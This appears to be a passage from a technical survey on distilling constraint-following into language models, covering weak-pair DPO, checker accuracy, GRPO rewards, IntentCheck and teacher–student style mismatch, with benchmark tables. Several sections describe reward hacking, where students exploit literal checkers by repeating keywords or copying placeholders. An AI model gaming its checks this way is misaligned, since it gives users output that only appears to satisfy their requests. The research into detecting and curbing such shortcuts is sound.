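All these students learned by SFT. DPO trains on pairs of responses, so even the better one may not need to be very good. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. For every prompt, they used a response from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the chosen one and a response from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the rejected one, without a judge. The student was Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model already trained with SFT. They compared the result with that of training on Tülu 3's own preference data, for which much larger models wrote responses and GPT-4o chose between them.

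| Model | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct (rejected responses) | 44.2 | 7.2 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct (chosen responses) | 64.0 | 17.8 | 57.5 |
| Student before DPO | 71.3 | 12.2 | 57.2 |
| Student after DPO on the small models' pairs | 78.6 | 36.1 | 63.4 |
| Student after DPO on Tülu 3's pairs | 80.4 | 32.8 | 63.0 |

The student gained 7.3 points on IFEval from a teacher that scored 7.3 points lower than it did. Tülu 3's data, which came from stronger teachers, added another 1.8 points, but that is only about ten prompts, too small a gain to show that the stronger teachers helped. When GPT-4o relabelled the small models' pairs, the student's IFEval score rose by only 0.9 points, so better judgments made little difference.

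Geng and colleagues explain the effect with a proof for logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. Let α measure how closely a model's parameters point in the correct direction, with 1 for a perfect match. If the better teacher has α_c, the worse one α_r and the student α₀, the useful signal is

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²).

The training signal is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other, even if both are worse than the student, and it shrinks as the student approaches perfection. Training improves the student if this signal exceeds the harm from teacher errors that reinforce the student's own. When models have many parameters, their errors rarely align, so this condition usually holds. Language models are far more complicated than the models in the proof, so the proof only makes the explanation plausible.

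With SFT, stronger teachers did help in their experiments. They trained the Tülu student on responses from Qwen2.5 models of increasing size, and its average over the 11 tests rose steadily with the teacher's strength. The student improved only when the teacher was stronger than it was. Two differences may explain why this seems to contradict the Larger Models' Paradox, in which Qwen2.5-7B often beat Qwen2.5-32B as a teacher. The 11 tests include knowledge, maths and code as well as AlpacaEval, and the Tülu student was larger than most of those that Xu and colleagues trained. A stronger teacher may raise the student's scores on objective tests without making its answers more appealing to a judge.

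With DPO, improving the chosen responses stopped helping much once they were about as good as the student's own. Pairing chosen responses from Qwen2.5-72B with rejected ones from the 32B or 14B model made the student worse. Geng and colleagues suspect that when both responses are much better than the student's, training the student to make the rejected one less likely suppresses good behaviour.

Another of their experiments shows a risk of using preference pairs for constraint data. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote about 6 bold section headings per response. SFT on responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81, because the student learned to write more headings rather than exactly three. That would suit a constraint that sets a minimum, but not one that requires an exact number.

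### When the pairs teach the wrong difference

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found no such IFEval gain when each preference dataset came from a single pair of models. Their student, OLMo2-1B-SFT, started at 61.6 and lost 0.3 points on average with these datasets, but gained 7.8 with the original preference data, which came from many models and a judge. They tried pairs from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families. Students of up to 8 billion parameters also did worse with single pairs than with the original data.

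They blame shortcuts in the data. Suppose the larger model of a pair uses a surface feature, such as bullet points, in a share p_c of its responses, and the smaller model in a share p_r. If the two write independently, a classifier that sees only this feature can identify the chosen response with accuracy

½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|.

If 80% of chosen responses and 30% of rejected ones used bullet points, guessing which was chosen from bullet points alone would be right 75% of the time. The student can then reduce its DPO loss by using more bullet points instead of giving better answers. Collecting more data from the same two models doesn't help, since the bias is the same in every batch. Qwen3-4B wrote the longer response in 82% of its pairs with Qwen3-0.6B, while the chosen response was longer in 55% of pairs in the original data. Students trained on pairs from only two models also learned to tell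 chosen from rejected responses much more accurately, but their benchmark scores did not improve as much.

If single pairs cause the problem, using more generators should reduce it. Curci and colleagues drew responses from nine models, again without a judge. Qwen1.5-4B-Chat's IFEval score changed by −0.05% with single pairs and by +9.1% with the nine models, and the other three students also gained on IFEval. But they ranked the nine models partly by the models' own IFEval scores and always took the chosen response from a higher tier than the rejected one. The gain could therefore come from a clearer difference in constraint adherence as well as from variety. In SFT, which has no rejected response to create such a shortcut, Feuer and Hegde found no benefit from blending generators.

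The two papers reach different conclusions about whether weak pairs improve constraint adherence, but their setups differ. Curci and colleagues did not test the Qwen2.5 pair that had worked best for Tülu. Until someone does, weak pairs are cheap to try but not a dependable replacement for stronger teachers.

Preference tuning can also lower constraint scores while raising win rates. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models also trained on size-based pairs, reports scores after each training stage. DPO raised the 32B reasoning model's AlpacaEval score from 69.1 to 78.6 but lowered its IFEval score from 83.9 to 80.6 and its IFBench score from 37.0 to 34.4. The 7B model's scores moved in the same directions. Reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards then raised the 32B model's final scores to 93.8 on IFEval and 68.1 on IFBench, but its AlpacaEval score fell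 back to 69.1.

### Cheap and expensive teachers on the same budget

Most of these comparisons use the same number of responses from each teacher, which favours models that need more compute per response. In *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) gave each teacher the same compute budget instead. They took compute to be proportional to parameter count, so Gemma2-9B could write three solutions to a maths problem for each one from Gemma2-27B. With three attempts, the 9B model solved 11% more of the problems in a standard set and found 86% more distinct correct solutions per problem. More of its solutions reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, but students trained on its data still did better. When each model wrote only one solution per problem, students trained on the 27B model's data did better.

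Bansal and colleagues also tested general instructions, using IFEval. In August 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro cost 35 times as much per output token as Gemini 1.5 Flash, so they collected one response from Pro and 35 from Flash for each of 5,000 instructions. All three Gemma students scored higher when trained on Flash's data. The 9B student's instruction-level score was 12.8% higher in relative terms. They did not report IFEval results for students trained on one Flash response per instruction, so Flash's data may have worked better because there was more of it or because its responses were just as useful.

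Extra responses help less when the bad ones aren't filtered out. In the maths experiments, Bansal and colleagues also trained students without checking the answers. Students trained on Gemma2-27B's data then did slightly better than those trained on Gemma2-9B's, although Flash's data still produced better students than Pro's. Two of the three students did better with five Flash solutions per problem than with 35, probably because the larger set contained more wrong answers.

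A cheap generator suits constraints that code can check, because the checks cost almost nothing. Pyatkin and colleagues measured pass rates of 21% for Llama-3.1-405B and 6% for Llama3-8B. The larger model has about 50 times as many parameters, so by the same cost rule a developer could buy 50 responses from the 8B model for the price of one from the 405B model. On average, three of the 50 would pass (50 × 0.06), compared with 0.21 for the single response from the larger model. But the three would tend to come from the easier prompts. If the 8B model can never satisfy a particular combination of constraints, more attempts won't help, and a stronger model may be the only source of a correct example.

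## How strong must the model that checks compliance be?

In reinforcement learning, the student learns from its own attempts, and the teacher only has to judge them. A model that writes mediocre responses can therefore still be a good teacher if it can tell when a response meets the constraints.

The systems in this section mostly use GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The student writes several responses to one prompt, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If response i gets reward r_i, its advantage is

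A_i = (r_i − mean) / (standard deviation).

Suppose two of five responses pass and get a reward of 1, while the other three get 0. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each passing response has an advantage of 1.22 and each failing one has −0.82. Training makes responses with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. If all five pass or all five fail, every advantage is 0 and the student learns nothing from that prompt.

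A checker's mistakes can do more harm in reinforcement learning than in filtering SFT data. A filter that wrongly passes one response in a hundred leaves about one bad example in a hundred. In reinforcement learning, wrongly passing a response makes the student more likely to write similar ones, which the checker also passes, a problem called reward hacking.

### When code is the only checker

Pyatkin and colleagues checked compliance with code instead of a language model. They wrote 29 new types of constraint by hand, along with code to check each one, and combined them with IFEval's 25 types. In AutoIF, by contrast, the teacher writes the checking code. The table shows the results for Tülu-3-8B-DPO, a student already trained with SFT and DPO.

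| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 | 68.7 | 68.7 |
| After, with code as the only checker | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 | 66.4 | 68.9 |

The 19-point gain on IFBench is the more impressive, because none of the benchmark's constraint types were in the training data. Maths and reasoning scores barely changed, and knowledge scores fell by about two points.

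With the same checking code, the student improved more by learning from its own attempts than from larger models' responses. Pyatkin and colleagues used the code to build DPO pairs from the responses of five models, the largest with 405 billion parameters. Training the SFT version of the student on these pairs gave 76.9 on IFEval, while training it on its own attempts at the same prompts with GRPO gave 85.8. The gap was smaller on IFBench, where DPO gave 25.2 and GRPO gave 28.6. One reason DPO did worse may be that the five models mostly solved the same easy prompts. Of the responses that met every constraint, 54% had only one constraint to meet and 2% had five.

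The drop on AlpacaEval shows the weakness of a checker that is accurate but literal. One training prompt poses a problem about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and also requires certain keywords, a minimum length and highlighted sections. The trained model repeated the required words in bold, over and over, without solving the problem. When GPT-4.1 judged responses against the prompts with the constraints removed, it rated those written before reinforcement learning higher.

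As a remedy, Pyatkin and colleagues added an 8B reward model. A response that passes the code check gains 1 if its quality score is above a threshold and loses 0.5 otherwise. This brought AlpacaEval back up to 31.6, recovering most of the student's lost conversational quality. But IFEval fell to 86.1, and IFBench fell to 30, which erased most of the gain on new constraints. That run lasted 1,100 steps, while their runs typically took about 2,000, so shorter training may explain part of the loss.

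### How accurate are language models as checkers?

For constraints on style or content, the checker has to be a language model. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how well different models do this. Each of its 3,486 test items has an instruction, a real model's response and one requirement, and the checker must decide whether the response meets the requirement. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on responses that pass and the accuracy on those that fail, so guessing scores 50.

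| Checker | Easier items | Harder items |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76.6 | – |
| QwQ-32B | 80.4 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.7 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.9 | – |
| GPT-4o | 84.4 | 56.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6 | 75.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9 | 63.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 83.0 |
| o3 | – | 84.8 |

Qwen2.5-32B is 11 points more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B, but Qwen3-8B, from the next generation, beats Qwen2.5-32B by 5 points. GPT-4o, which benchmarks of constraint following commonly use as a judge, does only slightly better than guessing on the harder items.

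These figures understate how accurate the models would be in ordinary use, because Pan and colleagues discarded every item on which four models agreed in a first pass. Models assigned the labels, which matched human labels on 85% of a sample of 160 items. The score for o3 is probably too high, because o3 helped label the harder items. *IF-RewardBench* (2026), another test of checkers, uses human labels because such benchmarks can be less reliable without human verification.

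How a developer uses the checker can matter more than the choice of model. Pan and colleagues asked two models to judge compliance with an instruction's requirements either all at once or one at a time, with or without an explanation before the verdict.

| Method | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, no explanation | 61.0 | 63.4 |
| All at once, with explanation | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| One at a time, no explanation | 69.0 | 75.5 |
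| One at a time, with explanation | 77.4 | 82.2 |

Qwen2.5-32B with the most careful method is 14 points more accurate than GPT-4.1 with the quickest one. The careful method requires a separate call for every constraint, and each call produces a longer output.

A checker that makes many mistakes can still be useful for training. Suppose it passes a share t of good responses and a share f of bad ones. Good responses then receive t − f more reward on average than bad ones, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. This difference is 1 for a perfect checker. On the easier items, it is 0.53 for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.30 for Qwen2.5-7B. Random errors weaken the signal but tend to average out over many responses. Consistent errors are more dangerous because the student can learn to exploit them.

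Errors in checking also affect the scores that papers report. Pan and colleagues had different models judge the same responses on CFBench, a benchmark of constraints in realistic requests. With the quickest method, the responses scored 80% when GPT-4o was the judge and 55% when GPT-5.1 was. The most careful method narrowed the range across three judges to 62–74%.

### Training one student with different checkers

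*VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) trained one student, Tülu 3 SFT, with several checkers. Its system uses code to check "hard" constraints on length, format and keywords, and a language model to check "soft" constraints such as style. The reward is the average of the two results. The table gives strict prompt-level scores for IFEval.

| Checker for soft constraints | IFEval | Multi-IF, turn 3 | CFBench |
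|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63 |
| None, code checks only | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 77.1 | 49.0 | 72 |
| IF-Verifier-7B | 80.0 | 52.7 | 70 |
| QwQ-32B | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72 |

The largest checker, Qwen2.5-72B, gave no better results than R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which has a tenth as many parameters. QwQ-32B gave much better results than both on IFEval. Unlike Qwen2.5-72B, the two smaller checkers are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The checker has to judge all of a prompt's soft constraints at once. The training prompts have 6.2 constraints on average, more than three-quarters of them soft, so Peng and colleagues suggest that the task needs step-by-step reasoning. This agrees with the gain Pan and colleagues found from explanations.

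Changing the checker for soft constraints moved IFEval scores by up to 7.6 points but hardly changed CFBench scores. This is odd, because IFEval has only hard constraints, which code checked in all of these runs, while CFBench also covers soft constraints. Perhaps a poor checker adds noise to half of the reward and so hides the accurate signal from the code. Each result also comes from a single training run, so some of the difference may be chance.

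Even the best model checker was a poor replacement for code on hard constraints. Before training, Peng and colleagues tested how often each method picked the better of two responses. When the worse one broke a hard constraint, code was right 60.6% of the time, QwQ-32B 31.5% and Qwen2.5-72B 19.7%. For soft constraints, the figures were 13.2%, 48.1% and 45.3%. (Scores below 50% probably mean that ties counted as errors.) The student scored 81.7 on IFEval when QwQ-32B checked every constraint in training, and 84.5 when code checked the hard ones.

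IF-Verifier-7B is R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fine-tuned on about 130,000 judgments from QwQ-32B. It recovered some of the larger model's advantage and needed one GPU instead of eight. Developers can therefore use a strong checker to train a small one, but a strong model must still produce the training judgments.

Adding a model checker may also protect general quality. The student trained with QwQ-32B as a checker rose from 7.9 to 22.0 on AlpacaEval 2, while the student that Pyatkin and colleagues trained with code checks alone got worse. But the two students started from very different scores, so the checkers may not explain the difference.

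### IFDecorator: hard but solvable constraints, and a check of intent

*IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) addresses two problems. A prompt is useless for GRPO if the student always passes or always fails, and a literal checker encourages the student to take shortcuts.

To get prompts of the right difficulty, Guo and colleagues began with 21,000 instructions from public datasets. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote eight responses to each one, and the pipeline kept the instruction if one to four passed. If more than four passed, the model added constraints and the pipeline tested the instruction again. If none passed, the constraints might have contradicted each other, so the model rewrote the instruction from scratch. After five rounds, 7,324 instructions were suitable and 10,772 were still too hard. They then removed maths, code and reasoning tasks, which the checker could not judge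 without reference answers. This left 3,625 instructions for training and 200 for validation.

Scripts test each instruction's requirements on matters such as format and length, and a model answers a list of yes/no questions about qualities such as style and coherence. In a further step, IntentCheck, the model works out what the user wanted and judges whether the response provides it. The reward is 1 if the response passes every check and 0 otherwise.

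IntentCheck is meant to catch shortcuts that a script would accept. For example, if a prompt asks for a blog post title in double angle brackets, a script that looks for paired brackets will accept the word "title" in brackets, copied from the example in the prompt. To measure such shortcuts, Guo and colleagues wrote separate trap instructions and looked for copied placeholders, empty list items, pointless repetition and copied section markers. These tests never affect the reward, so the student can't learn to avoid these traps specifically.

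IntentCheck lowered the rate of shortcuts on the trap instructions from 14.53% to 7.60%. With scripts alone, the rate peaked at 65.74% during training. Without IntentCheck, the student scored 90.0 on IFEval, higher than with the full system, so some of the shortcuts that scored well in training also scored well on the benchmark. A 7B model worked nearly as well for IntentCheck as the 32B model, so noticing that a title is missing does not seem to require a large model.

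The table gives the results with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the checker for every student. IFEval is strict and prompt-level.

| Student | IFEval before | IFEval after | FollowBench before | FollowBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.64 | 83.73 | 52.01 | 56.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.94 | 80.22 | 53.47 | 56.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.18 | 85.40 | 63.26 | 64.27 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 79.48 | 87.43 | 62.61 | 66.76 |

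The loop adds constraints from IFEval's own list, which probably partly explains why most of the IFEval gains are larger than the FollowBench ones. Qwen3-8B improved even though it was already better than its checker on both benchmarks, but its IFEval gain is only 12 prompts and could be chance. Its training prompts were also hard for Qwen2.5-32B, but many may have been too easy for Qwen3-8B.

Online training was essential. Guo and colleagues sampled 64 responses per instruction and used the same checks to build SFT and DPO datasets. The 7B students trained on these datasets scored 72.09 (SFT) and 71.53 (DPO) on IFEval, no better than before training.

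### A 7B checker against a 32B checker

Guo and colleagues also tested a 7B checker. The general average covers 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths and code.

| Student | Checker | IFEval | General average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Before training | 72.64 | 66.95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 81.89 | 64.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | 83.73 | 67.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Before training | 79.48 | 75.32 |
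| Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 87.43 | 75.28 |

The paper concludes that a model needs a capable checker to improve by supervising itself, because the 7B model lost general ability when it supervised itself and the 32B model did not. But this comparison changes the student and the checker together, so the 32B model may have kept its abilities because its checker was better or because larger students lose less in training. Separating these explanations would require training a 32B student with a 7B checker, which the paper did not test.

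The two runs with the 7B student are a fairer comparison, because only the checker changes. With the larger checker, the student scores 1.84 points higher on IFEval, a difference of ten prompts that could easily be chance. The 7B checker achieves more than four-fifths of the larger checker's gain. The 2.5-point difference in general ability is a better argument for the larger checker, but it is also uncertain, because large changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Llama-3.1-8B's average rose by 1.1 points after training with the 32B checker, although its score on BBH fell by 9 points and its score on a set of hard science questions rose by nearly 10.

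Qwen2.5-32B wrote the 7B model's training instructions and selected them for difficulty, so the 7B model wasn't entirely self-taught. The experiment shows only that a 7B model can do the checking.

The way the checker was questioned mattered, as in the tests by Pan and colleagues. When Guo and colleagues replaced the list of specific questions with a single question, the 7B student's IFEval score fell by 4.25 points and its general average by 3.15, even with the 32B checker. Both losses are larger than those from using the 7B checker. Keeping the instructions that were too hard lowered the IFEval score by 4.62 points.

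### A checker trained without a teacher's judgments

*Instructions are all you need* trains a 7B checker without labels from people or a stronger model. The method adds constraints to a request one at a time, and a model responds to each version. Suppose the first version asks for a formal tone and the second also asks for a text that suits children. The method labels the second response as meeting the new constraint and the first as failing it. Some labels will be wrong, since the first response may happen to suit children. Still, the method's ranking of responses closely matched human rankings, and a checker trained on human labels was not significantly more accurate.

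The next table compares checkers for one student, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. IFEval scores are prompt-level loose accuracy, and the last column gives the time to judge a group of responses with five constraints.

| Checker | IFEval | CFBench | FollowBench | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 61.7 | 36 | 41.7 | – |
| 7B, trained on the automatic labels | 71.7 | 42 | 49.1 | 0.3 |
| IF-Verifier-7B | 69.1 | 41 | 41.6 | 7.4 |
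| QwQ-32B, all constraints at once | 69.9 | 45 | 45.8 | 35.7 |
| QwQ-32B, one constraint at a time | 72.5 | 46 | 51.1 | 37.1 |

The 7B checker comes within a point of QwQ-32B on IFEval and is more than 100 times faster, because it outputs a probability instead of written reasoning. On CFBench, QwQ-32B leads by four points. The 7B checker also does better than IF-Verifier-7B, which learned from QwQ-32B's judgments. But the 7B checker was trained on the same set of instructions that it later checked, so it might do less well on unfamiliar ones.

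Code still checked the hard constraints, and removing those checks lowered the student's IFEval score by 4.2 points. GPT-4o wrote the constraints, so a stronger model contributed to the data even though it did no judging.

This 7B checker was also used to train larger Qwen students. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct rose from 82.4 to 85.0 on IFEval and from 59 to 63 on CFBench, and a 14B reasoning model rose from 74.9 to 83.7 and from 55 to 64 on the same benchmarks. A checker can therefore be much smaller than its student, at least when code handles the hard constraints.

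### When the student judges itself

*SEIF* uses copies of one model for every role, including a constraint writer that adapts to the student. One frozen copy of the latest student removes contradictory instructions, and another decides which constraints each response meets. The constraint writer's reward is 1 minus the share of constraints that the student meets. Impossible constraints would otherwise maximize this reward, so contradictory instructions receive no reward.

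Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 73.9 to 78.6 on loose IFEval after three rounds, from 47 to 51 on CFBench and from 55.1 to 59.0 on FollowBench. Further rounds added almost nothing. The table shows how much its scores fell when the researchers changed one part of the system.

| Change | IFEval | CFBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter for contradictory instructions | −3.2 | −6.0 | −4.1 |
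| Reward only for meeting every constraint | −2.6 | −2.0 | −1.8 |
| Original model judges and filters throughout | −1.8 | −2.0 | −1.9 |

Replacing the judge and the filter with newer copies of the student helps a little, but filtering out contradictory instructions matters more.

On 400 instructions with responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the self-judging model agreed with human annotators 73% to 74% of the time, so about one in four of its verdicts was wrong. Agreement stayed about the same over the three rounds, even as the student improved at following constraints. *SEIF* doesn't report how many of the errors were false passes, which would reward the student for its own mistakes.

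In a blind comparison, annotators preferred the trained model's response in 62.8% of cases and the original model's in 19.7%, which suggests that the trained model had not mainly learned to exploit these errors. Because annotators were told to put constraints first, this is stronger evidence of better adherence than of better general quality. The average score on five tests of knowledge, reasoning and maths was almost unchanged, at 28.0 compared with 27.7.

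The same student gained much less from copying a far stronger model. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with SFT on GPT-5.1's responses to an initial set of constrained instructions raised its IFEval score by only 0.3 points and lowered its CFBench score by one point. The two setups differ in training method and instructions as well as teacher, so the comparison doesn't show that GPT-5.1 would be a worse checker than the student itself.

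## Is it the capability gap that harms the student, or a mismatch of style?

Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on responses from GPT-5.1, a far better model, barely changed its IFEval score. One possible reason is the capability gap. A strong teacher's responses may depend on steps that a small student can't reproduce, so the student learns the wording without the skill. Another possible reason is style, since copying another model's habits of phrasing and layout may disturb what the student already does well, however good the teacher is.

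Suppose an 8B student can learn from either a 70B model that phrases its answers just as the student would, or another company's 8B model that is no more capable than the student but writes differently. If the capability gap causes the harm, the 70B teacher should harm the student and the 8B teacher should not. If the style mismatch causes it, the reverse should be true. A developer would address a capability gap by using a weaker teacher, but could address a style mismatch by keeping the strong teacher and changing how the student learns from it.

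The two explanations are hard to separate with real teachers, because a larger model usually differs from the student in both ability and style. The Larger Models' Paradox therefore fits either one. Most experiments on the question also used maths, code or reasoning puzzles, so they give only indirect evidence about constrained instructions. The main exceptions, which report IFEval results, are some experiments that trained on ordinary chat responses, distillation on the Tülu 3 dataset, and on-policy distillation.

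### Small students and strong reasoners

The best-known argument that difficulty harms the student comes from Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*. They had several teachers solve 7,500 maths problems, kept the correct solutions, and fine-tuned ten instruction-tuned students on them. They compared a 3B teacher with a 72B teacher, both Qwen2.5 models. They also compared two 32B teachers: Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which writes short solutions, and QwQ-32B-Preview, which writes long chains of reasoning that often express self-doubt. The table gives each student's average over five maths tests.

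| Student | 3B teacher | 72B teacher | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20.4 | 16.9 | 19.5 | 14.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 18.5 | 16.5 | 19.5 | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 33.0 | 32.2 | 34.2 | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39.4 | 39.7 | 43.4 | 40.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.2 | 32.8 | 33.1 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.3 | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.1 | 25.6 | 31.5 | 35.2 |
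| Qwen2.5-14B | 49.9 | 52.9 | 54.3 | 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 53.0 | 59.5 | 59.3 | 73.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 53.3 | 57.6 | 54.3 | 58.2 |

"Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners" reports a Small Model Learnability Gap, meaning that students of up to 3 billion parameters do not reliably benefit from long reasoning or from larger teachers. The evidence on long reasoning is stronger. All five students up to 3B did worse with it, and all five larger ones did better. With the 72B teacher, only the three smallest students did worse, and the 1.5B student's loss of 0.8 points is hardly a loss, since one of the five tests has just 30 problems and a single problem on it moves the average by 0.7 points.

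For the 3B Qwen student, the "small teacher" was the student's own starting model. The student learned as much from the 72B model as from itself, which is evidence against the idea that a stronger teacher's data is too difficult for a student of that size. The two models belong to the same family and probably write alike, so we would also expect little difference between them as teachers if the harm comes from a mismatch of style.

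The long-reasoning results are harder to explain by style. QwQ's style is presumably about as unfamiliar to Qwen2.5-32B as to Qwen2.5-0.5B, but the larger student gained 13.7 points from training on its long reasoning and the smaller one lost 4.7. A style mismatch could explain this only if larger models learn new styles more easily. Knowledge seems to matter as well as size, since a 1.5B model specialised in maths lost much less from long reasoning than the general 1.5B model.

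Li, Yue and colleagues also found that the words training changed most were mainly stylistic, such as "wait", "But" and "Let". So much of what the students learned was style, even in the experiments most often cited as evidence that difficulty harms the student.

### A missing baseline

The scores above were all measured after training. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) reran the experiments on the Qwen students with the published data and added each student's score before training. In most cases, training had made the student worse, whichever teacher it learned from, so the original comparison largely showed which teacher harmed the students less. Kajitsuka et al. suggest that the fine-tuning overwrote maths skills the students already had.

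This also casts doubt on Li, Yue and colleagues' proposed remedy of mixing one part large-teacher or long-reasoning data with four parts of the easier kind. The mixture raised the 3B Qwen student's score from 39.7 to 45.8. But the published code used batches of 20 examples for the mixture and 2 for ordinary training, so training on the mixture updated the student's parameters a tenth as often. When Kajitsuka and colleagues used the same batch size for both, a 7B student did as well or better with the large teacher's data alone.

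They also objected that the original experiments kept only problems both teachers had solved, which removes one of the main reasons to use a strong teacher, and that some experiments used students larger than the teacher, which developers rarely want.

The study used 15 BBH reasoning tasks on which the teachers beat the students by more than 30 points on average. The students had 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. One comparison was between 14B and 72B teachers, and the other was between a 32B teacher with short reasoning and QwQ with long reasoning. Each teacher contributed every training problem it could solve.

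This time, training usually helped. To detect a capacity gap, Kajitsuka and colleagues looked for tasks where the weaker teacher did better with the smallest students but lost its advantage as the students grew. Of the tasks on which training worked, 8 of 11 showed this pattern when they compared the 14B and 72B teachers, 2 of 10 when they compared short and long reasoning, and 1 of 5 when they compared the 9B and 27B Gemma-2 teachers. Some of these patterns are probably noise, because each task had only about 100 test problems and each student was trained only once.

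They conclude that the gap exists but isn't the dominant factor, and that a developer should choose the better teacher when one is much better. The clearest cases were closing sequences of brackets and sorting words alphabetically, where the stronger teacher supplied 1.3 to 1.9 times as many correct examples. On the bracket task, the students of the 14B and 72B teachers were 18.5 points apart on average. The difference shrank to 0.25 points when both teachers were limited to the same problems, so the stronger teacher's advantage came from solving more problems rather than explaining them better.

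That finding probably carries over to constrained data, since a stronger response generator also satisfies more of the difficult prompts.

Limiting both teachers to the same problems also gives the cleanest test of difficulty. The averages below come from the paper's results for the 15 tasks.

| Student | 14B teacher | 72B teacher | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 44.0 | 39.7 | 44.6 | 46.5 |
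| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64.7 | 66.0 | 63.1 | 64.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 74.1 | 72.5 | 71.7 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.9 | 79.2 | 80.3 | 79.7 |

The 0.5B student scored 4.3 points lower with the 72B teacher. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain this, since each average covers nearly 1,500 test problems. The same student also lost the most from the 72B teacher in maths. Results for the other three students don't consistently favour one teacher. Long reasoning helped the three smallest students and slightly hurt the 7B one, the reverse of the pattern in maths.

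Difficulty therefore looks like a real problem for the very smallest students, but a minor one at the 7B or 8B size that most work on constraints uses. Even the 0.5B student gained a great deal from the "wrong" teacher, since it had averaged only about 23 on these tasks before training. Kajitsuka and colleagues did not test constraints, and they list instruction following as an area for future work.

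### Teachers that do harm without being too strong

If a mismatch of style harms the student, even a teacher no better than the student should be able to do damage. Experiments from 2026 support this for maths. Researchers trained Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models on other models' answers to everyday requests, then gave them 200 problems from each of four tests. Some students did much worse at competition maths, although the training was not aimed at maths. Qwen models lost ability even when the teacher was Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. A line fitted across the student-teacher pairs predicts a substantial loss even when the two models are equally capable.

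The statistical unfamiliarity of a text doesn't explain the loss. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, correlated only weakly with the loss. Lists of three-digit numbers written by another model had higher perplexity for the students than that model's chat answers did, but training on the lists did much less harm.

The harm more likely comes from the student reasoning in another model's style. Qwen models normally format their maths with LaTeX and Markdown. After training on answers from an 8B Llama model, they stopped doing so and reasoned worse. Training briefly on chat answers that the student had written earlier restored most of its performance, so the ability was still there. Starting the student's response with some of its original output also helped.

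IFEval and MMLU scores mostly held up in these experiments. A multiple-choice answer takes one token and a typical IFEval response needs little step-by-step reasoning, so copying the teacher's way of reasoning can do less harm. With 200 prompts, though, a loss of a few points would be hard to detect.

Style can also break a constraint directly. When models trained on their own answers written in pirate talk, their maths performance barely dropped but their IFEval scores fell. AutoIF may have had a milder version of this problem, if LLaMA3-70B's student did copy a habit of starting answers with an introduction. An introduction is harmless in a chat, but it breaks an instruction to reply with only a title. Developers can often prevent this by adding a line to the teacher's prompt, as UltraIF did.

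TESSY, a method from April 2026, tests the style explanation on code. Training on data from GPT-OSS-120B lowered Qwen3-8B's coding scores, but not when the student supplied the style of the responses itself. The capability gap was the same in both cases, which suggests that difficulty was not the main cause, unless the student's wording also made the solutions simpler. For constrained data, the checker would have to run again on the reworded responses, because rewording can push a response over a word limit or drop a required keyword.

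### Where a stronger teacher helps

*Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mistral, a French AI company, used different teachers in two stages of training a family of small models. The students, with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, learned by matching a teacher's probabilities for each next token. In pretraining, when a model learns from general text, the 14B student did better with the 24B Mistral Small 3.1 than with the larger and more capable Mistral Medium 3. In post-training, when a model learns to follow instructions, the students benefited from the more capable teacher.

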